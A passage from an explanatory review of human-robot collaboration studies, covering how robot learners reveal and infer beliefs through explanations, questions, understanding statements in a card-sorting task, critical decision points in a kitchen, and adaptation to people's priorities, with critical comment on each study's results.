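People who got the full explanation knew more about what the scouts believed than people who got the brief one, but the scouts didn't learn significantly more from them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy to use the extra detail. Alternatively, a rough idea of what the scouts believed may have been enough to choose a good set of answers, since there were only eight possible sets on each round.

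A brief explanation may also have worked so well because it told people that a route was among the fastest available, which they might not have seen from the map. That would help them accept the right proposals even if they ignored what the scouts believed. So the experiment shows that explanations help robots learn, but not that the explanations work by correcting second-order beliefs.

The researchers also assigned the values, so people were teaching the scouts percentages from an on-screen panel rather than their own preferences. Explanations did not significantly change how much people trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination, which may have given people little reason to distrust them.

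### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A robot can also reveal its belief through the questions it asks, an idea that Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey developed in 2021. Suppose the robot is nearly certain that the woman wants soup, but doesn't know whether she likes her toast light or dark. It could ask her to choose between soup with dark toast and salad with light toast. Her answer may tell it something about the toast, but the question will make her think it still doesn't know which dish she wants. If it asks her to choose between soup with dark toast and soup with light toast, it learns about the toast and also shows her that it has understood she wants soup.

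The two aims can conflict, because the question that gives the robot the most information may show the woman very little of what it knows. Callaghan and colleagues study the distinction between feedback that seeks information and feedback that reveals it. Giving both every time could overload people, so their robot learner normally only seeks information, and reveals more when its teacher seems to have the wrong idea of what it knows.

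### A learner that notices a misunderstanding

The learner has to discover a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Each card has a colour, fill, number and shape, with three possible values for each. A rule uses one of these features and assigns one of its values to each bin. For example, red cards go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, while green cards can go in either. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 such rules. The teacher sorts a card, then the learner makes a statement about what it believes. They repeat this until the teacher thinks the learner knows the rule.

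A good teacher has to consider the features that don't matter as well as the one that does. Suppose she has put a red card in bin 1, which leaves 16 rules that fit, and now puts a blue card in bin 2. If the two cards also differ in fill, number and shape, 12 rules remain, but if they match in everything except colour, only 9 remain. A teacher who is thinking only about colour may not notice that the matching card rules out more.

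Callaghan and colleagues call this the representativeness heuristic, one of two biases included in the learner's models of the teacher. The teacher concentrates on cards that resemble the rule and overlooks those that would eliminate other rules, so she thinks the learner has understood more from her cards than it has. The second is confirmation bias. The teacher expects the learner's replies to be about the rule she is teaching, so she may miss the significance of a remark about shape.

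After every card, the learner updates its probabilities for the rules and for its models of the teacher. Each model includes what she would currently think the learner believes. The learner uses a fixed rule to decide what to say. It doesn't plan ahead, which would mean considering each thing it could say, how the teacher's beliefs would change, which card she would play next, and so on for the rest of the lesson.

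By default, the robot makes a confidence statement about something it would gain a lot by knowing, such as "I think the Class is Shape." The statement begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how sure the robot is. For each feature, the robot also computes the gap between its own belief and the belief it thinks the teacher attributes to it, averaged over the teacher models. When the gap exceeds a threshold that the researchers set by trial, the robot adds an understanding statement. For example, it might tell the teacher that she seems to want it to know that the feature is shape, but that fill is still possible. In the kitchen, the robot would tell the woman that she seems to want soup, but that it hasn't ruled out salad.

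### Thirty people teach three learners

Callaghan and colleagues tested this learner with 35 people and analysed the data from 30, after excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Everyone taught three virtual learners, in varying order:

- The full learner modelled what the teacher thought it knew, and could make understanding statements.
- The timed learner made only confidence statements, but made two of them whenever the model of the teacher would have called for an understanding statement.
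- The random learner made two confidence statements at random times.

An understanding statement gives the teacher extra information, so the full learner might have done better just by saying more. The timed and random learners control for this. Teachers could earn an extra dollar by ending the lesson as soon as the learner knew the rule, and less the longer they continued after that.

The main measure was how informative each card was, as a fraction of the most informative card available. In the example above, the best second card leaves 8 of the 16 rules, which is 1 bit of information. The blue card that differs from the first in everything provides 0.42 bits, and the one that differs only in colour provides 0.83. (These figures assume that the learner simply discards rules that don't fit.)

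Callaghan and colleagues first looked at cards that people played after hearing a single statement. All three learners say the same kind of thing at these moments, so any difference should come from when they choose to say more. The informativeness of the cards differed between learners (F(2,58) = 7.163, p < 0.002). The full and timed learners both got more informative cards than the random learner, but the researchers report no significant difference between the full and timed learners.

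The learners also differed on cards played after two statements (F(2,58) = 7.888, p < 0.0009), with the full learner getting more informative cards than either of the others. This suggests that the content of an understanding statement matters as well as its timing. The comparison excluded the random learner's first two turns because that learner can make two statements at the very start, when nearly any card is informative, which would have inflated its result.

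People also rated the full learner's feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. They were no more confident in what it had learned, and they didn't find it significantly easier or more pleasant to teach. Many wrote that they couldn't tell the learners apart. The full learner didn't significantly shorten the lessons or the time people spent thinking about each card. With the full learner, people played fewer cards before finishing than with the timed learner (p < 0.044), but the overall difference between the three learners wasn't significant (p < 0.082).

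Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people teach this learner better without necessarily noticing. That seems right, but two of the measures make it less clear that people do so because they know better what it believes. A teacher who underestimates the learner will keep playing cards after it knows the rule, and the number of these extra cards didn't differ between learners. A teacher who overestimates it will try to end the lesson too early, and teachers made only slightly fewer such attempts with the full learner, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

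The understanding statement may work in a simpler way. It gives the rule the teacher seems to have in mind alongside one the learner can't yet tell apart from it, so the teacher only has to find a card that distinguishes them. She could do this even if she had never been wrong about what the learner believes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people directly what they think the learner believes, as Yuan and colleagues did with their sliders.

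The study is nevertheless better controlled than Malik and colleagues' pilot, where people knew in advance which robot expected them to teach. But it is also a study of teaching rather than collaboration, since a card only informs the learner, while a cook also has to prepare the food.

### Leaving the revealing step to her

The robot can avoid some of these difficulties by arranging the work so that the woman's ordinary actions reveal what she wants. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for what they call critical decision points. These are states in which people with different goals would do different things next. For each pair of goals, the robot compares the probabilities of the person's possible next actions, and then adds up the differences:

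M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i(a_H | s, H), π_j(a_H | s, H))

Here H is the history of the task so far, π_i gives the probabilities of her next action if her goal is i, and D is any symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. The sum runs over all pairs of goals.

When the bread still needs slicing for both recipes, the human may be equally likely to slice it whichever dish she wants, in which case M is 0. At the last step of the meal, a literal human chops spinach 0.7% of the time if she wants soup and 50% of the time if she wants salad. If D is the difference between these probabilities, M is 0.49. A pedagogic human chops spinach 99.3% of the time if she wants salad, which raises M to 0.99.

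To reach such a state, the robot does work that many recipes share, like fetching a spoon or collecting water. This is unlikely to do any harm if its guess is wrong, and it uses up the uninformative steps, so that the person is left with the ones that reveal her goal. The robot looks four actions ahead and considers the five likeliest actions at each step. It scores each sequence by how many goals it would suit and by how much it would change the robot's belief. (As printed, the robot minimises a score that goes up with both, which would steer it away from critical decision points. The program presumably reverses the signs.)

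Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes that take 18.7 steps on average, and compared it with three others. In the first, the robot chooses actions that should change its belief the most, while also favouring the most likely recipe. In the second, it looks for critical decision points but ignores what has happened so far. In the third, Bayesian Delegation, it simply updates its belief from what the person does and helps with the most likely recipe. The table shows how many unnecessary steps the team took, in simulation and in two meals with a real robot arm.

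| Method | Simulation, average | Kale and tomato smoothie | Nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using history | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest change in belief | 7.0 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring history | 9.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the robot typically made its first correct guess within the first third of the meal and its last wrong guess around the middle.

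The lead is large, but it wasn't measured with ordinary users. One of the researchers played the human in both real meals. The simulated humans always took a valid step towards their recipe and had no beliefs about what the robot knew.

The method is attractive because the woman's choice about the spinach is informative even if she doesn't try to teach the robot or estimate what it believes. But a real person will probably form an opinion about what the robot knows anyway. If it fetches a spoon when she expected it to start on the soup, she may decide that it hasn't understood her, or she may find the action helpful and decide that it has. If she thinks it already knows that she wants salad, she may wait and leave the spinach to it, which will mislead the robot at the critical decision point.

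### When adapting earns trust

A robot that infers what someone wants still has to decide how to use that information, and people may not notice or care that it has adapted. Bhat and colleagues compared three robots in two experiments with 54 people in total, in which a person and a robot searched a town for threats. The first robot assumed that the person shared its priorities. The second estimated the person's priorities with IRL but used the estimate only to predict her trust and behaviour, and kept pursuing its own priorities. The third also estimated the person's priorities, and adopted them.

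When the robots started with a good guess at people's priorities, adopting each person's own priorities made no apparent difference to trust or team performance. When they started without one, people trusted the adaptive robot more and thought it performed better, although the team's measured performance was the same.

So adapting helped when the robot would otherwise have been wrong about the person, and it improved how people saw the robot but not how well the team did. Yuan and colleagues' explanations, by contrast, improved the scouts' estimates without increasing trust. But their scouts adapted in all three groups, so the study didn't compare robots that learned with robots that didn't. In Bhat and colleagues' experiments, people may have trusted the adaptive robot because they noticed that it was learning, or simply because it did more of what they wanted.
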